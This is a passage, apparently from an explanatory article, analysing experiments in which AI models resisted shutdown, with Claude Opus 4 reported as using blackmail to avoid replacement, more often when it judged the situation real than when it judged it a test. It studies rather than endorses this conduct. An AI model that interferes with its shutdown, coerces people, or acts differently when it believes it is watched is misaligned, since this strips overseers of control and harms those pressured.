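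The design of such tests may explain much of this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's experiment and found that the models stopped interfering with the shutdown when the instructions made clear that it took priority over the maths problems. The models may therefore have been confused about which instruction to follow. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. The scenario also gave the models an obvious opportunity for blackmail and few other ways to avoid replacement.

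These experiments don't show whether a model is protecting itself to finish its task or responding to the way the researchers set up the scene. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that don't want to die, so a model could be imitating those. A version of the removal test would rule out task completion as the explanation if a model that had finished all its work and expected no more still interfered with the shutdown.
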